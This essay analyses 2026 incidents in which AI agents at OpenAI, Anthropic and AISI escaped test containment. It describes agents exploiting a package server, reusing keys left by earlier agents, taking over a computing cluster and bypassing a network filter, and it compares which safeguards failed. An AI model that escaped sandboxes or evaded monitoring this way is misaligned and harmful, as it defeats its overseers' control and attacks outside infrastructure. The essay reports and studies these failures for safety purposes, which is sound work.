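CyberScoop reported in early August that two more organizations, including AISI, had disclosed unsanctioned actions by models. So many disclosures in a few weeks raise the question of whether a single contractor or piece of infrastructure caused all the incidents.

The three incidents described here had different causes. OpenAI's agents exploited the company's own package server, Anthropic's used an open connection in a contractor's environment, and AISI had deliberately allowed access. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also said that the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from its own. Anthropic's cases came to light when they did because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for them.

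Within each company, though, safeguards shared important causes of failure. OpenAI's package server supplied software, stood between the agents and the internet, and gave them a place to exchange messages. Taking control of it therefore defeated several protections that looked separate on a diagram, much like the stray voltage in Fowler's fuze. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, used them to regain control, and then took over a connected computing cluster.

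All three incidents at Anthropic involved environments from the contractor Irregular, so they count as consequences of one misunderstanding in that arrangement. A specialist firm that serves several AI developers could repeat such a mistake with each of them. Developers cannot treat the isolation of a contractor's environments as an independent safeguard if only the contractor has checked it.

The organizations also shared an outdated assumption. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than on research tests. Anthropic concluded that a test range containing only fictional targets may look safe when it is not. A mistaken idea similarly contributed to the Airbus A340's fuel emergency.

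### Pauses, repairs and another escape

OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, reported that the whole family of internal research models was shut down by 23 July, and halted training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. The shutdown process is not yet a dependable safeguard, because it missed this copy for six days. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt every run of a given kind.

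OpenAI's repairs rely more on independent safeguards than the original design did. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation. Technical controls should keep a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The company has also removed the package server from the environment where the tests ran.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company made the claim after studying the incident, and staff did not stop the evaluation after an alert on 27 June. The stricter rule that staff must pause unless they can quickly rule out a real problem is at least as important as the better monitoring.

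In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also strengthened its security protocols and made organizational changes.

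Despite these measures, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

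Requiring confidence is a weak condition unless someone states what evidence would justify it. The training guidelines that OpenAI published eight days after the September incident are a step toward such a statement. METR wants more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It has asked for independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active in an incident, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether the planned repairs would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

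AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and it is adding live monitoring. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work, and on 23 October it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

### Two readings of the incidents

Readers could take these failures as evidence that consequence-based arguments do not work for AI. The table separates the safeguards that models defeated from those that were missing or wrongly set up.

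| Incident | Defeated | Missing or wrongly set up | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Sandbox and limits on the package server | Isolation between agents, live monitoring of reasoning | Hugging Face's detection and response |
| Anthropic, April to July | None | Isolation from the internet, live monitoring of tests | The registry's removal of the package |
| AISI, July | None of AISI's own | Limits on internet use, live monitoring of tests | The maintainer's review, general network monitoring |
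| OpenAI, September | Network filter | Not publicly established | OpenAI's halt of the run |

The case against containment rests mainly on the two OpenAI incidents. In July, agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about, and more capable models will probably find more. OpenAI now says that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust."

The models' behavior also mattered. In later experiments by OpenAI, adding the system prompt and other software from its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has called the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). A developer who ignored behavior entirely would give up a large reduction in risk, although nobody yet knows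 whether that reduction would hold under other conditions.

On the other reading, the incidents discredit the safeguards but not the form of argument, because nobody had built or verified the safeguards to the standard that such an argument needs. This is clearly right about Anthropic, which would have found its mistake by checking each machine's connection before the tests. A fuze engineer who assumed that a barrier was in place without checking would not have a consequence-based argument either. The reading is also largely right about AISI, which had left internet access open and relied on the models to behave. AISI now accepts in its *Incident Report* that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

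OpenAI's July failure was partly a real defeat for containment, because a careful developer might also have missed the unknown flaws. But OpenAI had relied on a complex program as the only gate, given many agents the same credentials for it, and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the program. RCC 319, the test-range standard for flight termination systems, would not allow such a system to share so much with its vehicle without evidence that this was safe.

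The second reading is risky, however, because someone can say after any failure that the safeguard was not built properly. The public can learn nothing about the next failure from an argument that can be defended this way every time. Developers can avoid this problem only by stating beforehand what the safeguard must withstand, who has tested it and what result would count against it. None of the three organizations had published such a standard for the environments that failed.

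The September incident is the closest so far to a test of the first reading, because it happened after OpenAI had begun to tighten its networks. If the filter was part of the finished new design, a model defeated one of the layers that OpenAI had built with the July attack in mind, but if the filter was left over from the old design, the incident shows only that the repairs were incomplete. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing which safeguards were active in that run and how staff had tested them.
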